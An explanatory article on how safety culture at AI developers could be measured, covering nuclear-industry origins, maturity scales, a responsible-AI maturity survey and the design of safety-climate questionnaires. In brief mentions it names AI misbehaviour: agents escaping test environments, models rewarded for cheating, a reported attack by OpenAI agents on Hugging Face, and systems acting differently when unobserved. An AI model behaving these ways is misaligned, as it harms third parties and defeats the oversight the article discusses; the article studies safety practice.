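# Measuring safety culture among AI developers' staff and fitting training to each group

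## What is safety culture, and why measure it at AI companies?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that govern how an organisation treats danger. The term comes from nuclear power, and specialists now also use it in aviation, railways, hospitals, oil and chemicals, where they study safety culture with questionnaires, interviews and audits. Some of their methods assign an organisation a maturity level, on a scale from neglect of safety to safety built into all work. In the last few years, researchers and departing employees have begun to ask about the safety culture of AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train advanced general-purpose AI models. If culture matters there, the practical questions are whether anyone can measure it well enough to act on the result, and whether a company should give all its staff the same safety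 training or fit the training to what each group does.

### Where the terms come from

An advisory group on nuclear safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear technology, introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its summary report on the review meeting after the Chernobyl accident. The group expanded on the idea in 1988, in a set of basic principles for nuclear plants, and devoted a report to it in 1991 (IAEA, 1998).

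The 1991 report contains the definition that people still quote. Safety culture is the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which makes sure that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". (Some accounts date this wording to 1986; Rolina (2018), in *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture*, places it in 1991.)

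The definition requires attention to safety issues to match their significance, so a plant that focuses on handrails and neglects a reactor valve fails it. It covers both organisations and individuals. The IAEA's 1991 report starts with company policy (resources, management structures, self-regulation), then covers managers (responsibilities, training, rewards and sanctions, audit), and finally how individual workers respond. A plant full of careful operators can still fall short if the board gives them no time or money.

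A later IAEA leaflet distinguishes between how people behave ("the way we do things around here"), which an outsider can see, and the basic assumptions that staff share but rarely state. These assumptions make safety culture harder to measure because an assessor has to infer them from behaviour and from the norms that people express.

Safety climate has a separate and slightly older origin. In 1980 Dov Zohar, an Israeli organisational psychologist, published a questionnaire of 40 items (questions or statements that respondents rate) and tried it in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Judge, Mosher and Simpson, in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, credit him with the first formal definition. Griffin and Curcuruto quote him as calling climate a "molar and unified set of cognitions" about safety in the workplace. "Molar" means taken as a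 whole. Workers pick up many small cues, such as whether the foreman stops the production line when a machine guard is missing, and form one overall impression of how much safety matters.

Zohar found that workers in the same company largely agreed in their answers, and that a company's average climate score correlated with how well safety inspectors thought its safety programme worked. (A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no such relation.) The level of the climate depended most on what workers believed about management's attitude to safety and how relevant they thought safety was to production. The sample of twenty companies was small, and the correlation relied on inspectors' opinions rather than injury counts. Still, this was an early demonstration that a shared impression of safety exists and that a questionnaire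 can detect it.

A third idea is psychological safety, which Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined as a belief, shared within a team, that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, asking for help or raising a concern, without punishment or humiliation. The idea wasn't originally about accidents. Edmondson's 1999 paper *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* examined 51 work teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of the things that let a team learn, such as talking openly about errors, and tended to perform better.

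### A flawed test two days before a launch

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds a flaw in a test two days before the launch of a new model. The company relied on the test to show that the model refuses to help people break into computer systems, but the scoring script has been counting crashed runs as refusals.

Whether she tells her team that afternoon depends a good deal on psychological safety. She may have written the script herself, and half the company is waiting for the launch.

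Safety climate is what employees would say about safety at their company if surveyed today, including whether management takes it seriously when a deadline is close. It is the part of safety culture that a survey can measure, and it describes a single moment. Answers could improve after a postponed launch next month or worsen after a sarcastic remark from a director.

A company's safety culture shows in how it responds when a test turns out to be broken before a launch, and even more in the rules its staff don't think to question, which may not be written down. One company stops the launch until someone repairs the test and runs it again, and anyone who wants to ship anyway has to make the case. Another goes ahead unless whoever objects can prove that the model is dangerous, which they can't do with a broken test.

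Psychological safety, safety climate and safety culture can differ, and much of the confusion in discussions of "safety culture" comes from treating them as one thing. A team lead might thank an employee warmly for reporting a flaw, log it and still launch on schedule. Psychological safety is then high, but the culture is poor. Staff who have never seen a launch date conflict with safety might sincerely report that safety comes first. Their climate score would be good, but we would still know little about the culture.

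### Who handles which hazard

The engineer's discovery would also mean different things in different parts of the company. AI developers organise their staff in different ways, but six groups do most of the work.

| Staff group | Its work | Hazards it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Designs and trains more powerful models | Abilities that nobody predicted; training methods that reward a model for cheating |
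| Safety research | Tests models for dangerous behaviour and looks for ways to prevent it | Tests that miss a danger; findings that reach decision-makers too late |
| Product engineering | Turns models into services for customers | Safeguards that fail in real use; misuse that the design makes easy |
| Infrastructure and security | Runs the computers and controls access to them | Theft of a model; test environments that an AI agent can get out of |
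| Policy and commercial staff | Deals with governments, customers and the public | Claims about safety that go beyond the tests; sales for uses that nobody has assessed |
| Executives | Set launch dates, budgets and rewards | Schedules that leave no time to act on a warning; bonuses that favour speed |

Many of the worst possibilities involve gaps between the groups' responsibilities. In the example, the flaw falls under safety research, the launch date under the executives, and any last-minute filter under product engineering, so each group can reasonably believe that another is dealing with the problem. A single company-wide average would hide these gaps.

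Comparisons between groups usually include an effect size (d), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread. If product engineers average 3.5 out of 5 on a question and safety researchers average 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6, then d is 0.5.

### How an AI developer differs from a factory

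A press operator who removes the guard from his machine may lose his own fingers. At an AI developer, the engineer with the broken test won't be hurt whatever she decides. Any harm would fall mostly outside the company, for instance on a hospital whose records a criminal steals with the model's help. Nuclear power is in between, since a reactor accident can kill the operators and also contaminate the surrounding area.

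David Manheim, a policy researcher, treats this as a serious obstacle in his 2023 preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*. People pay attention to risks they face daily or suffer from themselves, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or affect someone else. In other industries, repeating checklists and drills keeps people mindful of present dangers. Manheim doubts that such routines can do the same for dangers that haven't yet appeared.

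AI developers also lack a long accident record. Airlines have decades of crashes and near misses to study, and their staff broadly agree about what kills passengers. AI researchers disagree about which risks are real, and Manheim points out that a safety culture usually depends on some agreement about this. There have been some AI incidents, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but they are few, and none is an example of the worst outcomes some staff fear.

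The contrast with older industries is only a matter of degree, though. James Reason, the British psychologist who wrote the standard account of organisational accidents, noticed that plants with many layers of defence also have an "absence of sufficient accidents to steer by", so people can easily mistake a year without accidents for evidence of safety. He recommended collecting and sharing what staff learn from incidents and near misses, so that people don't forget to be afraid. An AI developer could do the same, provided people like the engineer with the broken test speak up.

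### The case for attending to culture

Manheim argues that safety culture matters even when regulators require tests and audits, because rules depend on the people who carry them out. A required test helps staff who care about safety find problems they would otherwise miss. If staff don't care, they treat the test as a box to tick, and the company may even cheat, as car makers did with emissions tests.

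He thinks AI developers start from a bad position. Their habits come partly from universities, where openness is the norm and few researchers have had to think about harm from their work, and partly from start-ups, where people value speed. Companies don't select staff for an interest in safety culture, and cultures are hard to change once established. He contrasts this with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where a safety problem stops everything. That seems too generous to the older industries, since the IAEA introduced the term "safety culture" because of an accident at a nuclear plant, but his argument doesn't depend on the contrast.

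Manheim's paper makes an argument but does not measure any company. Evidence from inside AI companies has come mainly from departing employees. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future, much more capable systems, left in 2024 and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025).

David Robinson made the fullest version of the complaint in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its preparedness framework (the company's policy on dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

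Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong, and strengthening the safeguards. He argues that this method guarantees a failure every so often, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI developers to "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports" (quoted in People Matters), with enough redundancy and slow planning that one person's mistake doesn't end in disaster. He thinks new rules or laws won't achieve this by themselves, because the problem is the confidence of people who have succeeded by moving fast.

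He also reports that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe, according to *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, CursDeGuvernare's Romanian account of the essay. The people one employee met are a poor sample of a large company, but OpenAI could easily check by counting its staff with such experience.

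Robinson's argument about iterative deployment is more contestable than his tone suggests. OpenAI has long defended the practice by arguing that people can learn things from small failures now, with weaker models, that they could not learn in a laboratory. Nuclear power and aviation also developed through trial and error, with terrible harm along the way. The disagreement is about whether people could recover from the next failure. Robinson thinks they may not, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes a passage that puts the harm from an irreversible loss of control far above that of any single meltdown. If he is right, relying on correction afterwards is the wrong method, whatever its record so far.

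It is less clear how much AI companies can learn from older industries. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson asks for two changes. Companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and before they build much more capable systems, there should be new science to ensure that such systems choose safely when nobody is watching. The second request implies that safety experts in other fields, such as reactor engineers, don't know how to ensure this either.

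OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". In a longer version of the reply, published by CursDeGuvernare, he also listed changes under way: tighter security in research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, more work with outside evaluators, and better real-time monitoring.

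These are substantial commitments, and a purely careless company wouldn't be willing to hold back a product. But every item on Pusateri's list is a safety measure, and Robinson's complaint was about culture. If Manheim is right that the same measure can be a formality at one company and a real check at another, Pusateri's list could be entirely accurate and Robinson could still be right.

An outsider also can't settle the matter by weighing the two statements, because people who resign and write essays are not a random sample of employees, and a spokesman's job is to represent the company. Neither can speak for the thousands who stayed and said nothing in public. A well-made anonymous survey could at least show whether product engineers, security staff and safety researchers expect a broken test to delay a launch, and whether executives give the same answer. Manheim suggests that audits could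 be useful even where the culture is bad, because they could make a lack of safety that insiders only suspect known to everyone.

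## What does it mean to place a safety culture on a maturity scale?

To place a safety culture on a maturity scale, assessors find the level whose written description fits it best. There are usually five levels. If a company asks its staff about broken tests and launch dates and gets mixed answers, the scale gives its directors one way to judge whether the result is good or bad.

### From factory quality to safety culture

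The idea of a maturity scale comes from quality control. Goncalves Filho and Waterson (2018), in *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, trace it to Philip Crosby's Quality Management Maturity Grid, published in 1979. The grid has five stages: uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. At the first stage, managers don't know that they can manage quality. Across the stages, the grid covers such things as how a company handles its problems and what poor or good quality costs it as a share of sales.

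In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University adapted the grid to software development. Its Capability Maturity Model starts at "initial", where work is improvised and success depends on individual effort. At "repeatable", a team is disciplined enough to repeat what worked before. At "defined", the whole organisation has a documented standard process. At "managed" it measures that process, and at "optimising" it uses the measurements to keep improving. The model then spread to project management, human resources and eventually safety, according to RSSB's *Safety Culture ToolKit*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body.

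Software maturity levels describe procedures, which an assessor can ask to see. Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, came closer to describing culture when he sorted organisations by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people hoard information, blame is common and personal power comes first. In a bureaucratic one, information moves according to rules and tends to stay inside departments. In a generative one, people share information openly and treat failures as chances to learn.

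Westrum described three types of culture and didn't call them maturity levels. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, turned them into a scale in 2001. He renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative", put a "reactive" level below it and added a "proactive" level above. Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson developed the five-level version for the oil and gas industry in 2006, drawing on earlier literature and interviews. They wanted finer distinctions than Westrum's, in words that industry employees would recognise.

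Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed 41 publications on safety culture maturity from 2000 to January 2017, and 28 of them used levels derived from Westrum's types.

### One failed evaluation at five companies

The example of the engineer with the broken scoring script can illustrate the levels. Suppose she repairs the script and reruns the test the day before the launch. The test now clearly shows that the model helps people break into computer systems far more often than the company's limit allows. The general descriptions below follow *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health* (Curti, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), but the responses are invented.

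| Level | How the organisation treats safety | What happens to the failed evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pathological | Spends as little as it can and hardly talks about it | Her manager asks who told her to run the test again. The result stays in her folder and the launch goes ahead. |
| 2. Reactive | Improves things after an incident | The team lead agrees that it looks bad and puts it on the list for after the launch. He would have stopped if the last model had been in the news for a break-in. |
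| 3. Calculative | Has formal systems, with audits and incident reports | She files the form, and the release committee applies the written limit and delays the launch. A third run comes in just under the limit, so the committee approves it. Nobody asks why the runs differ. |
| 4. Proactive | Looks for problems before they cause harm | The schedule already has a week in it for failed tests. The team uses the week to fix the safeguards and to check whether the same scoring error has spoiled other tests. |
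| 5. Generative | Treats safety as part of everybody's job | Product engineers hear about the result within the hour and stop their own preparations. The executives want to know which earlier launches relied on the script. |

In *Safety Culture*, a paper on theory and practice, Hudson defines a culture partly by how its members respond to unusual situations, and he argues for looking at such situations.

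But an assessor could learn little from the launch date alone. Companies at the top three levels all delay the launch, at least for a while, and a reactive company would too in the month after a scandal. The assessor has to find out why people stopped and what they did next.

### How assessors arrive at a level

Most models use a grid. Each row is a dimension, an aspect of safety culture that assessors score separately, such as management commitment, communication, training or reporting. Each column is a maturity level, and each cell briefly describes the dimension at that level. For reporting, the reactive cell might read "people report what they can't hide", and the proactive cell "people report near misses and hear back".

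Assessors can fill in the grid using a workshop or a questionnaire. In a workshop, small groups of employees read the five descriptions for a dimension, choose the one closest to their workplace, and defend the choice to each other. With a questionnaire, employees rate a series of statements, and the assessor converts their average rating into a level using fixed cut-off points. Interviews, audits and company records can support either method.

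An assessor who wants one level for the whole organisation needs a rule for combining the dimensions, and these rules vary considerably. Curti and colleagues list the methods of 17 studies published from 2021 to early 2024. Four of the studies divided an average score into intervals. Others matched the evidence to written descriptions, ranked scores, or combined these methods. In a study of Iranian drilling companies, Jahangiri and colleagues based the overall level on how often participants chose each level. None of the listed studies set the overall level by the weakest dimension.

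The rule for combining scores across dimensions can change a company's overall level. Suppose an AI developer is at level 4 for management commitment, training, communication and learning from incidents, but at level 1 for reporting, because people who bring bad news tend to lose their projects. The average is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 3.4. If level 3 covers averages from 2.5 to 3.5, the company is calculative (level 3), even though none of its five dimensions is at that level. Using the most common level would make it proactive (level 4), and using the lowest would make it pathological (level 1).

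The right rule depends on how the dimensions work together against a particular hazard. In the case of the failed evaluation, someone has to know how to run the test, report the result, get it to the right people and persuade them to act, and the warning is lost if any of these steps fails. Suppose there are five such steps, each independent of the others. Four rely on strong dimensions and each succeeds 90% of the time, while the fifth relies on the weak dimension and succeeds 10% of the time. The chance that the warning gets through is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. Making the four strong dimensions perfect would raise this only to 10%, while bringing the weak one up to 90% would raise it to 59%.

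Now suppose instead that the five dimensions act as separate checks, and any one of them can stop the hazard alone. With the same numbers, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 1 in 11,000. One weak dimension hardly matters here, and even the average makes the company look worse than it is. (Independence is a generous assumption in this case, since a habit of punishing bad news would probably weaken the other checks too.)

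When weakness in one dimension is enough to let a hazard through, the weakest dimension should set the maturity level for that hazard. Examples include the suppression of a test result and the theft of a model, since a thief needs only one way in. Averaging the dimensions is wrong in both cases, because it lets a company offset silence about test results with excellent training.

One drawback of the weakest-dimension rule is that a company's overall rating stays the same if it improves on every dimension except its weakest. The rule is also sensitive to measurement error, because the lowest of several scores is often one that random error has pushed down. If all five dimensions were truly at level 3, and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of half a level, the lowest score would average about 2.4. I would therefore expect a sensible assessor to report all five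 scores and to gather more evidence on the lowest before drawing conclusions from it.

### A maturity survey of companies that use AI

The nearest thing to such a scale for AI is a five-level model of "responsible AI", a broad term that includes privacy, fairness, reliability and security. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, built the model in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. They then surveyed 1,000 companies in 19 industries in February and March 2024, each with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The respondents were senior executives familiar with their company's decisions on responsible AI.

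The survey produced two scores for each company. Organisational maturity covers plans, processes and leadership. The executives answered eight questions by choosing one of five descriptions, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average. On training, for example, a company at level 2 offers ad hoc courses project by project. At level 4 it gives everyone with responsibilities for the subject a one-time course fitted to their role, and at level 5 that training is ongoing. (The scale takes for granted that training fitted to a role is better than general training, which needs evidence of its own.)

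Operational maturity covers safeguards in actual AI systems, such as tests against attack. The executives first picked the risks relevant to their company and then went through a list of measures against those risks. A measure earned 100 points if it was fully in operation and nothing otherwise. The same cut-offs turn both averages into levels:

| Level | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0 to 12.5 |
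| 2. Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 |
| 3. Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 |
| 4. Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 |
| 5. Optimized | 87.5 to 100 |

Managed was the most common level of organisational maturity, and 9% of companies reached Optimized. The average score for operational maturity was about 35, with 7% of companies scoring zero and 0.8% reaching Optimized. No company reached the top level on both.

Reuel and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between planning and doing, and warn that companies may look better prepared than they are. Their interpretation is plausible, but the scoring may explain some of the gap. A company halfway through introducing every safeguard on the list would score 0 for operational maturity, but it would score 50 for organisational maturity if it were halfway up every organisational scale.

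The operational score also counts only executives' answers about risks they had already recognised, so a company lost no points for lacking a safeguard against a risk it had overlooked. Reuel and colleagues found that companies which named more risks tended to score lower, and suggest this is because more risks are harder to manage. The scoring could produce the same pattern if companies are worse at handling the risks further down their lists.

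The organisational score is also an average, so it has the weakness described above. A company with 100 points on seven questions and 0 on the eighth would score 87.5, on the border of the top level, whatever the eighth question was about.

The survey provides little direct evidence about AI developers. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence*, a report on the same survey, says that 38% of companies only buy AI models, 33% only develop them, and 28% do both. Most of those developers must be companies such as banks, retailers and manufacturers, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced general-purpose models. The survey also measures governance more than culture. An executive can say whether the company has a process for handling failed tests, but may not know whether the engineers use it.

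Executives may also rate their companies too highly, a risk that Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. BCG (2021), another consultancy, had earlier surveyed organisations on responsible AI and concluded that many overrated their own maturity.

The same answers can give a different picture on a different scale. In its own publications, Accenture used four stages instead of five. Its summary sheet (Accenture, 2024) placed 8% of companies at the first stage (principles established), 78% at the second (programme built), 14% at the third (programme put into practice) and none at the fourth. A typical company is therefore one step from the top in the academic paper but two in Accenture's version. Accenture sells advice on moving up, which is a reason to be cautious about a scale that places no company at the top.

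These figures are now more than two and a half years old, and Stanford and Accenture do not seem to have repeated the survey. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025) presented a peer-reviewed version under the same title in June 2025, but it uses the answers from early 2024. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on a separate survey of about 500 organisations, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. Any difference between its results and the older ones could reflect different questions rather than improvement by companies.

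### Whether the ladder is a ladder

Unlike a list of types, a maturity scale implies that its levels have a natural order, that organisations climb them one at a time, and that higher levels are safer.

The order is easy to accept at the ends of the scale. Hardly anyone would rank a company that hides failed tests above one that discusses them. The popular models disagree about the middle. In the Bradley Curve, which the chemical company DuPont developed in 1995, the third of four stages is "independent", where safety rests on personal commitment. Hudson's third level of five rests on formal systems. Mark Fleming's model, which the British safety regulator published in 2001, has a third level called "involving", where workers start to cooperate actively with management. An organisation with committed staff and few written procedures, which may well describe some AI research teams, could rank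 quite high on DuPont's curve and low on Hudson's ladder.

Goncalves Filho and Waterson think the underlying problem is a lack of theory. The publications they reviewed usually define safety culture and then describe levels, without explaining what moves an organisation from one level to the next. Without that explanation, there's no good reason to expect the levels to follow the same order in a new industry.

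The claim that organisations must climb the scale one level at a time has even less support. In Fleming's model, they progress by building on the strengths of each level and removing its weaknesses. Goncalves Filho and Waterson compare this with "Whig" history, which presents the past as steady progress towards enlightenment. They point out that beliefs about safety in real organisations come and go, and sometimes relapse quickly as workloads, budgets and policies change. Andrew Hale, a safety scientist at Delft University of Technology, said in 2006 that researchers knew almost nothing about whether or how a company can climb the scale. He called for studies that follow companies over several years.

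Such studies still seem to be scarce. None of the 17 studies that Curti and colleagues reviewed used a maturity model to test whether a workplace safety measure had worked. Checks on the models themselves are also rare. Only two of the 12 new models in that review had been tested for validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to.

Whether companies must move through the levels in order matters for AI developers because a reactive organisation learns from its accidents. If every company had to pass through that level, an AI developer could become proactive only after some harm had happened, which would be too late if the harm were an irreversible loss of control. However, the evidence does not show that the sequence is compulsory. A new company could hire people from aviation or nuclear power, leave time for failed tests in its first launch schedule, and start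 at a higher level on those dimensions.

Hudson is certain that organisations higher on the scale are safer. "When we look back, it always was the culture", he says of accidents in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. But looking back is a poor test, because an investigator who knows that a rig exploded will find signs of a bad culture more easily than one who visits a similar rig that didn't. A fair test has to place organisations on the scale first and count accidents afterwards. Hale also objected that nobody had established whether every company should aim for the generative level, at the top of the scale, or whether it would be enough for most of them to reach the calculative one.

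### A scale to argue over

The best defence of maturity models requires giving up most of these claims. Goncalves Filho and Waterson suggest that the process of using a model may matter more than the resulting level. They draw on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's distinction between "hot" and "cool" media, by way of a paper on job attitudes. A formal questionnaire is hot because it provides a lot of data but involves little participation, while a discussion is cool because people have to complete it for themselves. Employees who reach a judgement by arguing about it are more likely to feel it is theirs, and their arguments also reveal reasons that a rating from 1 to 5 would hide. Shell's Hearts and Minds programme, which asks staff to sort cards with descriptions from the five-level ladder, did not start out as an assessment tool.

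Loose wording does little harm in this use. A model for the British construction industry uses new names for the levels, which are "starting blocks", "getting going", "walking", "running" and "sprinting". A Brazilian team replaced "generative" with "sustainable" because local staff would understand it better. These changes make organisations harder to compare, but they help people in a workshop recognise their own workplace.

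Suppose the AI developer from the worked example held such a workshop on reporting. The product engineers choose level 4, thinking of service outages, which the company investigates quickly and without blame. The safety researchers choose level 1 because they remember that the last person who delayed a launch was treated badly. Each group is right about the reports it handles, and a compromise would describe neither accurately. The managers learn that the company handles reports of problems well unless they threaten a launch, and they can act on that without deciding which level the company is on.

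If the scale is defended as a way to start a discussion, a company can't advertise its level, and a regulator can't make a certain level a condition for a licence. Goncalves Filho and Waterson warn that comparisons and league tables invite people to game the results. An employee whose bonus depends on reaching level 4 has an incentive to report level 4. They also concede that the results of different discussion groups are hard to compare, which makes it difficult to check the reliability of the results. A company that wants to know whether it has improved since last year needs a measure that would give the same result twice if nothing had changed.

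## How is a safety culture survey built and tested?

A survey needs more than sensible questions to give the same result twice when nothing has changed. The people who build one choose the dimensions to measure, write more items than they need, and ask experts or ordinary staff to check the wording. They then try the draft on a real workforce, use statistics to drop weak items and test whether the rest belong together, and finally compare the scores with evidence from outside the survey.

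The Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire, or NOSACQ-50, is a good example of these steps, partly because its developers published what went wrong. Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011), in *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, describe how a team from the five Nordic countries started with the construction industry in 2003 and produced 50 items on seven dimensions. The questionnaire is now available in more than 50 languages. NFA (2026), the Danish research centre for the working environment, counts over 950 studies and 140,000 respondents.

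### Choosing the dimensions

The Nordic team defined safety climate as the perceptions a group shares of how its managers and members deal with safety, so they excluded a respondent's own attitudes, behaviour and sense of danger. They had some evidence for this choice. The psychologist Sharon Clarke had pooled 19 studies and found that perceptions predicted accidents better than attitudes did. Other researchers suspected that people are more inclined to give the respectable answer when asked about their attitudes. The team included a dimension in the questionnaire only if theory or earlier research linked it to safety motivation or safety outcomes.

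Hospitals use other instruments, including the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ). It was developed from a questionnaire for cockpit crews, through a version for intensive care units, according to *Teamwork and Safety Attitudes in Complex Aortic Surgery at a Dutch Hospital*. Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006), in *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, reported results from 10,843 healthcare workers in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. The SAQ's common short form has 30 items on six dimensions. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published its own hospital survey in 2004, and the 2019 revision has 32 items on ten dimensions.

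| Subject | NOSACQ-50 | SAQ | AHRQ hospital survey (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Priority, commitment and competence; empowerment of workers | Perceptions of management | Supervisor support; hospital management support |
| Blame after an error | Management safety justice | Not separate | Response to error |
| Colleagues | Workers' commitment; workers' priority for safety and refusal of risk | Teamwork climate | Teamwork |
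| Talking and learning | Communication, learning and trust in colleagues' competence | Safety climate, in part | Communication openness; communication about error; reporting of events; organisational learning |
| Formal safety systems | Trust that they work | Not separate | Not separate |
| Strain and conditions | None | Working conditions; stress recognition; job satisfaction | Staffing and work pace |
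| Handing work over | None | None | Handoffs and information exchange |

An AI developer that copied one of these lists would also copy its gaps. In the example of the failed evaluation, safety researchers have to pass the result to product engineering and the executives, and only the AHRQ survey scores that kind of handover separately. Job satisfaction, which the SAQ includes, could mislead, since some employees may be happy because launches are never delayed.

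Survey designers also have to decide whether to ask about each level of management separately. NOSACQ-50 covers "managers and supervisors" together because its developers feared that building workers couldn't reliably tell the levels apart, and separate questions would have doubled or tripled the number of items. At an AI developer, this would combine answers about the team lead who thanks the engineer for her report with answers about the executive who keeps the launch date. The AHRQ survey separates the two levels, as does the version of the SAQ that Deilkås and Hofoss (2008) tested in a Norwegian hospital (*Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ)*).

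### Writing the items

Most items in these surveys are statements, and respondents rate how much they agree with each one. The faults below are common, and the examples are invented items for a survey of an AI developer's staff.

| Fault | Weak item | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| "I" where the group matters | I report failed evaluations promptly. | People on my team report a failed evaluation on the day they find it. |
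| Attitude instead of behaviour | Safety matters more to me than launch dates. | When a safety test fails close to a launch, my team stops until someone has explained the result. |
| Double-barrelled | My manager welcomes bad test results and passes them on. | My manager welcomes bad test results. / My manager passes bad test results on. |
| Leading | Our industry-leading safeguards make me confident in our launches. | Our safeguards are strong enough for the models we launch. |

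Few people will admit to reporting failures late, but they can describe their team with less embarrassment. The workgroup items in NOSACQ-50 therefore begin "We who work here", and the researchers treat each respondent as an observer of the group. In the first trial, 8% to 19% of the variation in climate answers was between building sites, compared with 4% for answers about the respondent's own motivation. Kines and colleagues take this as support for the "we" wording, but the support is weak because motivation would probably vary less between sites whatever the wording.

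Psychological safety needs some "I" items, because a frightened employee may be the only one on her team. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First*, surveyed 2,257 employees of a consulting firm and used both kinds. One item was "I feel safe offering new ideas, even if they aren't fully-formed ideas", and another stated that members of the work team raise concerns about plans or decisions. They then averaged all 11 items into one score, which hides the employee who sees her colleagues speak up and doesn't dare to do so herself. (The average was 3.91. The paper's description of the method gives a seven-point scale and a table of results gives a five-point one, so the same number could mean slightly below neutral or clearly positive.)

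A survey can ask about a group's behaviour without asking respondents to admit their own violations. The full questionnaire, NFA's *Nordic occupational safety climate questionnaire* (2019), includes the statement "We who work here break safety rules in order to complete work on time". An AI developer could use this almost word for word. Other items, such as those on tidy workplaces or safety rounds, would need more rewriting, and any rewritten item needs to be tested again.

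Established questionnaires have faults too. Item 10 of NOSACQ-50 is about whether management tries to design safety routines "that are meaningful and actually work". Someone who thinks the launch review has a sensible purpose but never catches problems cannot answer this accurately.

### Cutting the list

The Nordic team's first draft had 67 items. To check the 41 about the workgroup, the team wrote the definition of each dimension on a separate sheet and printed each item on a card. Six people with no background in safety research then put each card on the sheet that seemed to fit best. The team preferred lay people to experts because lay people were more like the eventual respondents. On average, the six put a card where the team intended only 52% of the time, and for some items none of them did. The team reworded, moved or deleted items, which left 65 for a trial with 753 construction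 workers in all five countries.

A smaller pilot should come before a trial of that size. At an AI developer, a dozen people from different staff groups could read the draft aloud and explain how they arrive at each answer. If product engineers take "safety incident" to mean a service outage while safety researchers take it to mean a dangerous model, the item can't be used to compare the two groups, and statistical analysis can't correct for this later.

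After the trial, an analyst runs a factor analysis, calculating how strongly every pair of items correlates and looking for a small number of underlying factors that could have produced the pattern. Suppose three items on reporting bad results correlate at about 0.6 with each other, three items on launch pressure do the same, and correlations between the two sets are only about 0.2. Two factors would fit this pattern well. If the correlations between the sets were also about 0.6, one factor would be enough, and any separate scores a company published for reporting and launch pressure would measure the same thing.

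An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Analysts consider removing items with low loadings or with sizeable loadings on several factors. In exploratory factor analysis, they derive the factors from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, they decide beforehand which items belong to which factor and check how well that model reproduces the correlations among the items, preferably using data from new respondents.

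The Nordic team had expected one dimension for management and six for the workgroup, but the trial suggested three for management and four for the workgroup. Among the workgroup dimensions, priority for safety and refusal of risk correlated at 0.91, so the team merged them. They also merged trust in colleagues' competence with communication and learning, which correlated at 0.89. They kept the three management dimensions separate, although these correlated at 0.83 to 0.86. A statistical test favoured three management factors over one, but deciding which dimensions to merge was still partly a judgement. So a company shouldn't read much into a small gap between its scores for, say, management justice and empowerment.

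The team removed 20 items after the trial. Nine had worked differently in different countries, and most of the others had low loadings or overlapped with the wrong dimension. This left two management dimensions with only four items each, so the team wrote five more, which brought the total to 50.

They also found a factor that reflected the wording of the items rather than safety. Some items are reversed, so agreement counts against the workplace, as with "Management looks the other way when someone is careless with safety". Positive and negative items tended to form separate clusters because some workers had ticked the same answer down the page without noticing the change of direction. The team excluded 93 of the 753 respondents for this. They kept the reversed items in later versions, reasoning that removing them would make the statistics look better but hide the careless answers.

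The original answer scale also caused trouble. It had five steps, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle, which some respondents seemed to use for "I don't know". The team gave 139 construction workers either that version or one without the middle step. The answer options didn't line up in order from a poor climate to a good one for 22 items on the five-step scale, compared with only three on the four-step scale. NOSACQ-50 therefore has four steps, though this forces a choice on people who are truly undecided. Many employees of an AI developer will never have seen a safety test delay a launch, so a separate box for "I haven't seen this situation" would be safer than making them guess.

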